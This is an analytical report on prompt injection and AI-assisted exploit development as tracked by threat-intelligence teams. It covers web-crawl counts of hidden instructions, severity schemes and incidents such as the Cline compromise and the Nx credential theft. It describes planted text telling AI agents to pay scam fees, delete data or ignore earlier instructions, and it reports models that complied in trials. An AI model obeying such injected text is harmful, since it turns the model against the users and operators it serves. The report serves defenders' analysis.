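# Prompt injection and AI-assisted exploit development as seen by threat-intelligence teams

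## Prompt injection, exploits and how threat-intelligence teams observe them

Security companies, AI companies, government agencies and academic researchers produce threat intelligence: they collect and publish evidence on who attacks computer systems, how and why. Two of the dangers they now report from real attacks involve language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. One is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The other is AI-assisted exploit development, in which attackers use a model to find software flaws and write code that takes advantage of them.

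Prompt injection and AI-assisted exploit development now appear in the reference works that defenders share. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps two public catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems generally, and ATLAS covers attacks on systems that use AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) describes rehearsal exercises for defenders. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

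### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A developer who builds a product on a model writes its instructions in ordinary language, such as a request to summarise a page or sort job applications. The product joins those instructions to the material needed for the task, and the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates the developer's sentences from a stranger's. David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that inside a model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only ever the "next token". In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) also trace the weakness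 to applications that put the developer's instructions and other people's data into one natural-language context, with no dependable way to preserve the boundary between them.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. In David C's view, these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable.

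In a harmless example of prompt injection, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page about garden sheds. The page's owner has added a line, hidden from human visitors, that asks any AI reading it to include a recipe for flan. The assistant fetches the page and places its text alongside the user's request. The model has no reliable way to tell that only one of the two requests came from the user, so the summary may end with a recipe even though nobody broke into a system. Recipe requests like this exist on the web. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, places them in its lowest class of severity.

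Indirect prompt injection is prompt injection through content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a code file. The attacker needs no account with the assistant and never communicates with it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input. Jailbreaking, a related technique, means getting a model to do something its developer's safety rules forbid, often by lying about who is asking and why. The attacker is then usually the person using the model and doesn't deceive any other user.

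Publishers define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. The May 2026 issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series by Google's threat-intelligence group, covers attackers who lied to Gemini about their profession. A caption calls such pretexts "a simple form of prompt injection", but the appendix classifies the same behaviour as jailbreaking. In November 2025, Google had compared similar pretexts to social engineering, the security term for tricking people. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in a 2022 blog post, wants the terms kept separate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on a report by the US standards agency NIST, he wrote that the agency had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

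The disagreement over terms matters when comparing figures. Typing a pretext into one's own chatbot account and hiding a line of text on a web page are attacks with different victims, so a total that combines them doesn't show how common either is. It is clearer to use "jailbreaking" for the pretext and "prompt injection" for text that makes a model act against the person or company it is working for.

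Prompt injection is more dangerous when the target is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Developers usually build agents on an agent framework, software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to plan and act. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported the argument of Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security body OWASP, that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions through an agent. For example, an agent that can read and send a user's email might forward private letters to a stranger. Fogel pointed to Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside world, but warned that researchers have already made attacks work with only two of the three.

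### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Public vulnerabilities get a number in a shared international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit, because making one that works reliably on other people's machines requires more work than noticing the flaw.

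If an attacker finds a flaw and uses it before the software's maker knows of it, the flaw is a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to prepare a fix. If a well-meaning researcher finds it first, the researcher normally tells the maker, who publishes a fix. The flaw is then an n-day, a vulnerability already public, usually with a fix that many users have not installed. By comparing the old and new versions of the program, an attacker can work out what was wrong and build an exploit for machines that have not been updated. *Google*, a news story by Mancini (2026) for The Hill, quotes the company's November 2026 warning that attackers now use autonomous AI systems for this whole procedure, from reading the update to building the attack, with no human involved. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, said in the same announcement that the methods themselves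 were not groundbreaking. The change was in the speed and scale with which attackers reach unfixed flaws.

In May 2026, Google described criminals who were planning a mass attack with a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the intruder still needed a valid username and password. It relied on a logic error, an unjustified assumption of trust that the programmer had written into the code. Conventional testing tools can miss such errors because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and the faulty code can appear to work correctly. Google argues that leading AI models are better suited to finding them because they can compare what the programmer seems to have intended with what the program does.

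An exploit is also only one part of an intrusion. MITRE's ATT&CK divides intrusions into 15 stages, called tactics, each defined by the intruder's aim. Two come before entry. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning, and in resource development, the attacker assembles tools, accounts and servers. Initial access is getting into the network. From there, the intruder tries to run malicious code, keep a foothold, gain higher permissions and avoid notice. Later stages include moving to other machines, collecting data, taking it out of the network and doing damage. Real intrusions skip and repeat stages, and an intruder may use an exploit to get in or, later, to gain higher permissions.

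Google classifies AI-assisted exploit development as resource development. It is hard to study largely because the work happens on the attacker's own machines, or in a conversation with a chatbot, before the victim's network has recorded anything. An exploit can leave traces when it runs, but the victim usually can't tell from them how it was written.

### AI as the attacker's tool and as the target

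Google's May report sorts cases by the role AI plays. In some, AI is the attacker's tool, used for tasks such as writing code, studying a victim or choosing the next step. The victim need not own any AI. In other cases, the attacker targets an AI system that somebody else runs.

Both categories include more than the two threats defined above. Google found that attackers, like other users, most often use AI as a tool for research and troubleshooting. AI systems can also be attacked by means other than prompt injection. Google described malicious packages disguised as add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and the compromise of LiteLLM, a software component that connects applications to several companies' models. These are supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that victims then install, and they long predate language models. According to Google, attackers in early 2026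 had made no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models and were targeting the software around them.

In some cases, an AI model is both a target and a tool for the attacker. The trade publication SecurityBrief Asia, summarising Google's report on the third quarter of 2026, described attacks through public software libraries that used prompt injection to influence how AI coding assistants and AI security scanners judge malicious code. A scanner misled in this way is the target of the injection but also helps the attacker. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that Google examined in May, combines the roles differently. It uses Gemini as a tool by sending it a description of the phone's screen and turning the answer into taps and swipes. The malware also carries out jailbreaking from the victim's phone, using a built-in prompt that gives the model a harmless-sounding role to get past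 the safety filters.

### Who can see what

The evidence comes from six kinds of observer. Each misses different things, and none sees an attack all the way from planning to damage. In the table, telemetry means records that a company's products or services send back to it in normal use.

| Vantage point | Who holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls and internet scans | Researchers and scanning companies; some archives are public | Text that somebody has planted | Whether any working AI system read the text or obeyed it |
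| AI providers' logs | The company that runs the model | What attackers asked for, including requests that failed | What attackers did with the answers, and their use of other models |
| Security products | The vendor, through customers' telemetry | Attacks that reach customers | Non-customers, and attacks that the product does not recognise |
| Incident response | Specialists whom victims call in after a breach | What the intruder did in the network, and the damage | Preparation on the attacker's side, and victims who never call |
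| Exposed attacker servers | Whoever finds them, often security researchers | The attacker's tools and notes, sometimes exchanges with a model | Attackers who leave nothing open, and much of what happened to victims |
| Decoys (machines set up to attract attacks) | The researchers or companies that run them | Attempts, with little innocent traffic to confuse matters | Consequences for a real victim |

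Outsiders can check some of these findings far more easily than others. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines. Another team could repeat that search, but nobody outside Google can repeat an analysis of Gemini's logs. Google does have the advantage of combining several sources. Its May report drew on Gemini, the company's own research and the incident-response work of its subsidiary Mandiant, and CyberInsider reported that the third-quarter issue drew on a similar mixture.

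Attackers also try to keep their activity out of provider logs. Google saw some pool many accounts across several companies' models and send requests through relays that hide who is making them. Others can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. A provider that finds little misuse in its logs therefore learns more about its own service than about attackers in general.

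When analysts lack proof, they attach a confidence level of low, moderate or high to a judgment. The level expresses how sure they are, given the quality of the information and how well it agrees, and is not a measured probability. In the case of Google's zero-day, the company did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no conversation to show. It still stated "high confidence" that some AI model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into a weapon. That judgment may be persuasive, but it is an inference from the form and content of the code.

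Many of the publishers also sell protection. Unit 42's article lists four Palo Alto Networks products in its summary, before the analysis. The November 2026 issue of Google's series is titled *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), and its description pairs the shift to autonomous attacks with a Google product that defends against them. David C, who has nothing to sell, advises buyers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection. An AI company also has an interest in its models' reputation, and Google's remark that leading models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise" applies to its own models. None of this makes the findings false, and these companies hold records that nobody else has, but it is sensible to give more weight to their specific observations than to their headlines.

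### Four grades of evidence

Threat reports often describe an attack as seen "in the wild". The phrase means that someone used the attack for a real purpose, outside research. It does not imply that the attempt succeeded, and reading it that way causes much confusion. Claims about attacks can be sorted into four grades to avoid this.

An attack is **demonstrated** when researchers have made it work under conditions they control. It is **attempted** when someone outside research has tried it or put it in place, whatever the outcome. It has **succeeded** when the target did what the attacker wanted, meaning that the model followed the planted text or the exploit let the intruder in. It has **caused harm** when a victim lost something as a result, such as money, data or the use of a system. The recipe in the summary would count as a success without harm.

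The evidence in a report can be weaker than its tone suggests. Unit 42 wrote that attackers were actively weaponising indirect prompt injection, and its leading example was a scam page for "military glasses" carrying hidden text addressed to AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42 also said it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt. Google's zero-day case is no stronger, since the company thinks it may have stopped the planned attack before it began. Khodayari and colleagues counted planted prompts on the web, then separately tested in controlled trials whether models would obey them. The count is evidence of attempts and the trials are a demonstration, but even together they do not show that an attack succeeded in the field.

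MITRE has a comparable scale for ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The top level does not distinguish a failed attempt from a damaging breach, though that distinction is often what matters most here. A listing in ATLAS may rest on research alone, whereas MITRE's *Contribute* page for ATT&CK excludes anything known only from a laboratory, so a listing in ATT&CK means that real attackers have used the technique.

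Analysts of AI-assisted attacks need to assess separately how far an attack got and how sure they can be that AI contributed to it, because the evidence for each often comes from different places. Incident responders may establish beyond doubt that a company lost its data, while the case for AI's involvement rests on the style of a script found on one machine. Conversely, a model provider's logs can contain an attacker's whole conversation with a model but no sign of whether anyone used the resulting code in an attack.

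## Searches of the public web for hidden instructions

The public web is the easiest place for outsiders to measure indirect prompt injection, because anyone can download a page and look for text addressed to machines. Between February and July 2026, academic researchers and several companies published searches of this kind. Two of them used the same archive, and some of the others found the same pages, but their descriptions of the hidden text differ greatly. Depending on the study, the text is mostly an attempt to thwart data-collecting bots, mostly pranks and experiments, or an active campaign of fraud and sabotage.

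### A count across 1.2 billion pages

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published the most fully documented search, the only one that reports both the number of pages searched and the number of prompts found. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot of the web, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts. A host is roughly one website or server and may hold a single page or many thousands.

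Because there was so much text, the researchers searched it for a fixed list of phrases. They collected known injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, and identified recurring patterns, such as telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions or take on a new role. They then swapped in synonyms, which gave them 3,963 search phrases.

Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as actual injections, so a match alone is weak evidence. Two reviewers therefore grouped matches that had the same wording and position on the page, judged whole groups together where they could, and read the rest individually. They checked whether the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader or only described or quoted one. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl (43%).

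The researchers made an exception for response headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. They accepted every match in a header as genuine, since such a phrase has hardly any innocent reason to be there. That seems reasonable, but it means they accepted about half of the final collection under this rule, without reading the matches to check them.

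The 12,075 prompts were on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts. The prevalence is therefore:

- 9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000, or about 8 pages per million
- 285 ÷ 24,834,442, or about 11 hosts per million

The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387 prompts on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers searched directly for the phrases and retrieved only matches. These additional cases help describe what people plant, but dividing them by 1.2 billion would not give a valid rate.

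Neither rate measures an AI agent's chance of meeting a planted prompt, because agents don't choose pages at random. Prompts were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. An agent that sticks to well-known sites should therefore meet fewer of them, though one that follows search results might meet more if a scammer has pushed a page up the search results.

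The page count is also a poor guide to how many people are planting text. When the researchers grouped the 15,387 prompts by wording, they got 363 templates, and 54 covered 95% of the prompts. One template, which tells the AI to send its user to a particular address, occurs 1,262 times on a single host. Another occurs on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the combined collection, and almost always once per host. One unusual type of header has nearly identical figures, so a single operator or piece of server software may account for all of these cases. Khodayari and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that the practice is becoming routine, though they say their data show no coordination.

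### What phrase matching misses

These figures are a lower bound. The reviewers removed false matches, so nearly everything left in the count is an instruction to a machine, but they could not recover prompts that the search missed because they contained none of the 3,963 phrases. These could include prompts in languages other than English, in disguised spelling, or inside images, as well as polite requests without a command to ignore earlier instructions. The search also could not reach pages behind a login or detect hidden text that sites show only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and leave their size as an open question.

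The gaps affect which kinds of prompts were collected as well as how many. The researchers found that 99% of the prompts try to replace the model's task, and they suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. But phrases for replacing the task were prominent in the search list, so the result partly reflects the choice of search terms. The study also probably undercounts serious attacks more than pranks, because thieves have good reason to avoid wording that filters commonly catch and pranksters don't.

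Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies (Microsoft, 2026). The links were behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. None of the examples that Microsoft prints contains a command to ignore the model's instructions, so a search for that kind of phrase would have missed them.

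### Who plants the text, and why

Site operators planted 81% of the prompts found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for other people, such as job advertisements, and about 2% came from users, such as in forum comments. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the whole collection by meaning and labeled each group with one or more aims, so the rows below overlap.

| Apparent aim | Prompts | Hosts |
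|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots, for instance by getting them to use a telltale word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Changing the AI's output for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two are hard to separate. With only 2,042 hosts in the collection, at least 1,617 must have prompts of both kinds. Some of the printed examples combine a notice against using the site's content for AI training with a demand for useless output. The people who wrote them seem to want to interfere with scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. They are technically attackers because they try to override the AI operator's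 instructions, but they do so on their own websites and against uninvited programs.

Prompts with a more obviously harmful purpose are rare. The 13 attempts to extract secrets make up less than 0.1% of the collection, and 157 prompts, about 1%, contain commands meant to damage a database or computer. Khodayari and colleagues think customer-support agents are the most likely targets of both. These agents may have access to customers' records, so even a few such prompts could matter. Promotional prompts are more common but very unevenly distributed across websites. One website accounts for 541 of the 542 prompts demanding that an AI cite a page as a source.

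Most of the prompts are invisible to people. About 70% are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and metadata for search engines. The researchers found the other 4,608 in the ordinary body of a page, and opened those pages in a browser in January 2026. The page's styling hid 2,703 of these prompts, and only 236 were visible. Another 1,583 were no longer there, and the remaining 86 were on pages that failed to load.

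Hiding text from people is weak evidence of malice on the public web, because a site owner who wants to confuse scrapers without annoying readers has the same reason to hide it as a fraudster does.

### Trials with the collected prompts

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the prompts the team had found. They drew 100 different prompts, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four formats: plain text with the code stripped out, the page's HTML code, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers inspected the results of all 5,200 runs by hand.

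The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, at 8% on plain text. The rate across all models was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in a page's structure. The code can show that a sentence was in a comment or in invisible type, but once a developer's software strips the code away, the sentence looks like any other.

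The snapshot result is the best support for this explanation. Many pages were too long for the models, so 20% of runs with HTML and 26% with raw responses ended in errors, and a model that fails to produce a summary can't obey a hidden instruction. Snapshots caused errors in only 3.5% of runs, and the models still complied less than a third as often as with plain text. There may also be a simpler cause. As the researchers describe the formats, only the raw response includes headers, so a model reading any of the other three would never have seen a prompt in a header.

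The two closed models in the trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six cases a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

The 1.6% figure does not measure the share of planted prompts that work on the web. The researchers sampled distinct prompts, so a text found on one page counted as much as a text found on a thousand, and many of the texts were crude. The models had a single task and no tools. An agent with a longer task and permission to act might do better or worse. Laboratory tests with purpose-built attacks are separate evidence.

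A crawl also can't show whether any working AI ever read the text. *Prompt Injection Experiment*, a small trial from April 2026, tested this by hiding harmless instructions on Martin Monperrus's website for 11 days. Each instruction asked visiting agents to contact an address and report two details, but none of the 48 outside requests that the site logged contained both. Crawlers belonging to OpenAI and Baidu sent part of what the instructions asked for, but crawlers routinely follow addresses they find on a page, so a partial response is weak evidence that a model understood and obeyed the instruction. The trial stopped after somebody reported the hidden text to the hosting company. Incident reports provide better evidence about working systems.

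### Severity ratings based on intent

Companies that sell security products have found similar text and described it in more alarming terms. Unit 42 sorts planted prompts into four levels of severity by what the writer seems to want:

- **Low:** pranks, nonsense and attempts to keep scrapers away.
- **Medium:** attempts to bias a judgment, such as the rating of a job applicant.
- **High:** scams, phishing and unauthorised payments.
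- **Critical:** destroying data, leaking confidential information or crashing a system.

Unit 42 sorts cases by intent because defenders have little view of which techniques succeed. This is sensible, but the resulting rating measures how much harm a prompt would do if it worked, not how likely it is to work. A single hidden line telling an AI to delete its database is rated critical. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande, reports a comparable attempt to erase the files of anyone using an AI assistant and describes it as unlikely to succeed.

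In Unit 42's telemetry, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The text was most often left in plain view (37.8%). Nearly a fifth was hidden in attributes of the page's code, and styling concealed another 16.9%. About 85% relied on social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. Unit 42 gives no totals, so the 14.2% could represent a handful of pages or thousands.

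Its strongest case is the scam advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The writer put 24 separate injection attempts into the page, used several kinds of concealment and disguise, and labelled the methods in the code. Even without a confirmed success, this much effort by a seller to get past an AI reviewer is better evidence of criminal interest than a large number of jokes would be.

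Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, describes ten cases that the company found using four search phrases. One page contains instructions for any AI with access to a payment account to send $5,000. Other cases are much less clearly attacks. Hidden text on one website forbids AI systems, on copyright grounds, to answer questions about the page and requests a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes this as denial of service. On another site, a comment in the code labels the hidden text "AI funnies", and Sewani suspects the label is there to make the text look harmless if someone inspects it. A case listed as theft of a secret key also mentions the kind of token that players hunt for in hacking competitions, so the page may be a puzzle.

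Sewani argues that shared templates across several sites suggest organised tooling rather than isolated experiments. The argument is weak, because people copy well-known phrases from jokes and tutorials. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition and still saw no coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a news article about the Forcepoint and Google searches, reported that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani also writes that all ten cases end with a real-world action, but the evidence is the text on the pages, with no record of an AI acting on it.

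### Scams aimed at agents that can pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 post by the security company Zscaler, provides the best evidence that somebody is building pages for AI agents that can spend money. It describes a website that poses as documentation for a Python package. The operator filled the site with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for help with the package. An agent working on a programming task might then open the site and find hidden text presenting a $3 licence fee as the normal way to fix an error. The site offered both agents and human visitors payment by card or cryptocurrency.

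Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories leading to similar sites. This is more organisation than the other studies found, though one person may have done all of it.

Zscaler's researchers gave an agent a web browser and a simulated means of payment with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Four models paid the fee that the page demanded, two of them Meta's Llama models and two Google's Gemini models. This is a serious result for agents that can make real payments, but Zscaler reports no comparison test with the hidden text removed. The page also openly demands the fee from people, so some of the models may have paid because of the visible scam and not because of the injection.

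Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling AI systems to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers supplied the real site for comparison. One model accepted it when given other sources but not the official site, and a different model accepted it when shown the fake alone.

These results come from a sandbox, an isolated test system with no real money, though Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were for larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that they may date from earlier attacks. In its post, Zscaler identifies no agent outside its own tests that paid, and no victim who lost money because of an agent. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated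 by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, goes further and attributes financial losses to the two campaigns.

### Signs of growth

Google's team searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion and attempts to keep AI away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of prompts were meant to steal data, and the example the team gave was a website author's own experiment. The team repeated the search on snapshots of the web from different months and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

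Google publishes no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary between two and three billion pages, and a larger snapshot would contain more prompts even if they were no more common. The Google team saw little of the more advanced technique that researchers published in 2025. The team expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents grow more capable and attackers automate their work.

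Khodayari and colleagues retrieved older copies of their 9,676 pages from the Internet Archive and found a prompt in 66% of the copies from a year earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 93% from three months earlier. They conclude that planted prompts last a long time. But the sample included only pages that had a prompt in October 2025, so it missed pages whose owners had already removed one. The January 2026 visits suggest that prompts are less persistent, since about a third of those in the body of a page had disappeared within roughly three months. Because of how the sample was selected, the archive figures are also compatible with growth but can't measure it.

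*Hidden prompts in HTML*, an article by the web-data company Dataprovider, reports that the number of sites containing one well-known phrase jumped in July 2024 and kept rising through 2025. Dataprovider puts the number of sites only in the "dozens", and the rise may have as much to do with the phrase's fame as with attackers. The evidence makes some growth likely but doesn't establish how fast it is or how much of it is malicious. Neither of the two Common Crawl searches covers anything after February 2026.

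### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where each team looked.

| Study | Material searched | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one web crawl, plus two internet scanners | 15,387 prompts | Finds only known phrases |
| Google | Several monthly web crawls | 32% rise in malicious cases | No counts |
| Unit 42 | Company telemetry | Shares of aims and methods | No totals |
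| Sewani | Company telemetry, four phrases | Ten cases | No measure of how common they are |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites that it had observed | Two campaigns | No measure of how common they are |
| Microsoft | Links in email over 60 days | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Covers only promotion |

A web crawl collects pages with little regard to whether they are dangerous. A security company's telemetry probably contains a larger share of suspicious pages, because its products look for them. Common Crawl also skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away, and those owners may be especially inclined to plant text against bots.

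The effect of sampling is clearest in the figures for visible text. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its prompts in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of 15,387 (1.5%) were visible. Headers explain part of the difference, since Unit 42 has no category for them. But even excluding headers and generously assuming that every prompt that had vanished by January was once visible, the visible share in Khodayari's collection would be only about a quarter. The two teams must have looked at rather different sets of pages or counted them differently. There is a similar gap in the share of destructive prompts, which was 14.2% for Unit 42 and about 1% for Khodayari and colleagues, although their categories don't match exactly.

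The teams also disagree about what is malicious. Google does not count pranks, promotion or attempts to deter AI agents as malicious. Unit 42 gives most anti-scraping text its lowest severity rating, while Sewani counts a refusal to let AI discuss a page as an attack on availability. Microsoft uses the word "poisoning" for marketing by legitimate companies. A hidden line telling AI systems to stay away from a website could therefore count as copyright protection, a low-severity injection or a denial-of-service attack.

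Commercial interest probably adds to the alarm. Forcepoint, Zscaler and Unit 42 all tell readers that their products protect against the threat they describe. That interest seems to affect their conclusions more than their observations, since the pages they describe existed and readers can examine much of the evidence themselves.

Adding the companies' lists together would count some pages twice. The page requesting $5,000 is on both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, and a site selling running shoes is on both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Three short lists would be unlikely to overlap if fraudulent pages of this kind were very common, so there may have been few to find. However, the later teams may have started from Unit 42's published list, in which case the overlap does not indicate how many such pages exist.

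## Incidents in which injected text reached a working AI system

An investigator needs either the system's own records or an effect visible to outsiders to show that a working AI system obeyed injected text, and both are scarce. Most documented cases come from software development, because programmers were among the first to let AI agents run commands. Open-source projects also work in public, so outsiders can submit text that an agent may read, and anyone can examine the damage afterward.

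The table sorts the main cases by the highest grade that the evidence supports.

| Case | What the AI system could do | Highest grade | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Read a company's email and files | Demonstrated | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Amazon Q, a coding assistant (July 2025) | Run commands on a programmer's computer | Attempted | A fault in the attacker's code |
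| Ambient Code, a software project (February 2026) | Review outsiders' contributions | Attempted | The model refused |
| Trivy's add-on for code editors (early 2026) | Run commands on a programmer's computer | Attempted | Loss of the right to publish |
| Freysa, a public contest (November 2024) | Release money from a wallet | Succeeded | A player won |
| Nx, a set of programming tools (August 2025) | Search a programmer's files | Caused harm, with AI in a supporting role | Withdrawal of the packages |
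| Cline, a coding assistant (February 2026) | Run commands in the project's build system | Caused harm | Withdrawal of the package |

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025, an outsider got a prompt into the code of Amazon Q, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official update. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the added code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. The attempt therefore failed more because of that error, whether accidental or deliberate, than because of any defence. The outsider got in through a conventional weakness, an automated build process to which Amazon had given more access than it needed.

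A month later, attackers published altered versions of the Nx packages, which ran a script on every computer that installed them. The script looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found an AI coding assistant on the machine, it started the assistant and asked it to help with the search. The script then uploaded the results to public pages in the victims' GitHub accounts, where researchers found thousands of stolen credentials.

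Secrets were certainly stolen in the Nx attack, but it is hard to measure how much the AI assistants contributed. The script also collected secrets without them, so the theft didn't depend on the prompt, though the prompt may have made it larger. The attack is also an unusual kind of prompt injection, because the malicious code was already running before any model read the prompt, and the code addressed the assistant as if it were the user.

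### The Cline package

Attackers seem to have got into Cline's systems through prompt injection. Cline's developers used a bot built on Anthropic's model Claude to sort "issues", the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a project's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take control of the bot through text in an issue. The bot ran inside the automated system that builds and releases Cline, so an attacker who controlled it could work towards getting the credentials for publishing a new version.

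Khan made the flaw public on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown attacker used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, the public registry where programmers download JavaScript packages. The version stayed up from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and anyone who installed or updated Cline during those roughly eight hours also got the AI agent OpenClaw, without being asked.

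The attacker needed more than the injection. Snyk describes a chain of well-understood weaknesses, with no new technique. After injecting instructions into the bot, the attacker tampered with stored files that several automated jobs shared, then exploited a badly designed credential system. Better separation between the bot and the release process could have contained the attack even if the bot followed anyone's instructions.

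The evidence for the last step is firmer than for the first. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, citing the project's security advisory, reports that an unauthorised party obtained a publishing token, a kind of password for releasing packages. The link from the bot to the token is a reconstruction. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, concludes that a bug hunter found Khan's test before Khan published it and used the same injection to steal the secrets. It also reports that Cline first learned of the flaw on 1 January, more than five weeks before Khan went public.

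Khan had also been experimenting with the flaw, so traces of an injection might have been Khan's own. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Khan denied testing openly on Cline's repository and said the trial had used a copy. If that is true, somebody else attacked the real project. Cline is probably the clearest public case of indirect prompt injection leading to harm, although the injection, unlike the unauthorised release, is a well-supported inference rather than an established fact.

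The size of the harm is less clear than some headlines suggest. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the Linux news site LWN, repeats an estimate by the security blog grith.ai of about 4,000 downloads. That figure may overstate the number of machines affected, because automated systems also fetch packages and one programmer may fetch the same package several times. The confirmed harm is that programmers received OpenClaw, an agent with full access to their computers, without their consent. This is serious, but many people install OpenClaw on purpose, and receiving it falls short of a theft. An attacker with the same access could have distributed something far worse.

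### The attacks on GitHub build systems

Within days of the Cline release, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking the build systems of other open-source projects. The security company StepSecurity documented the campaign. InfoQ (2026) reported that the attacker targeted seven projects, including software from Microsoft and the security company Aqua Security, and ran code in five of them. The account described itself as an autonomous agent powered by Claude. Much of the interest in the campaign came from that claim, but the attacker also targeted AI in two places.

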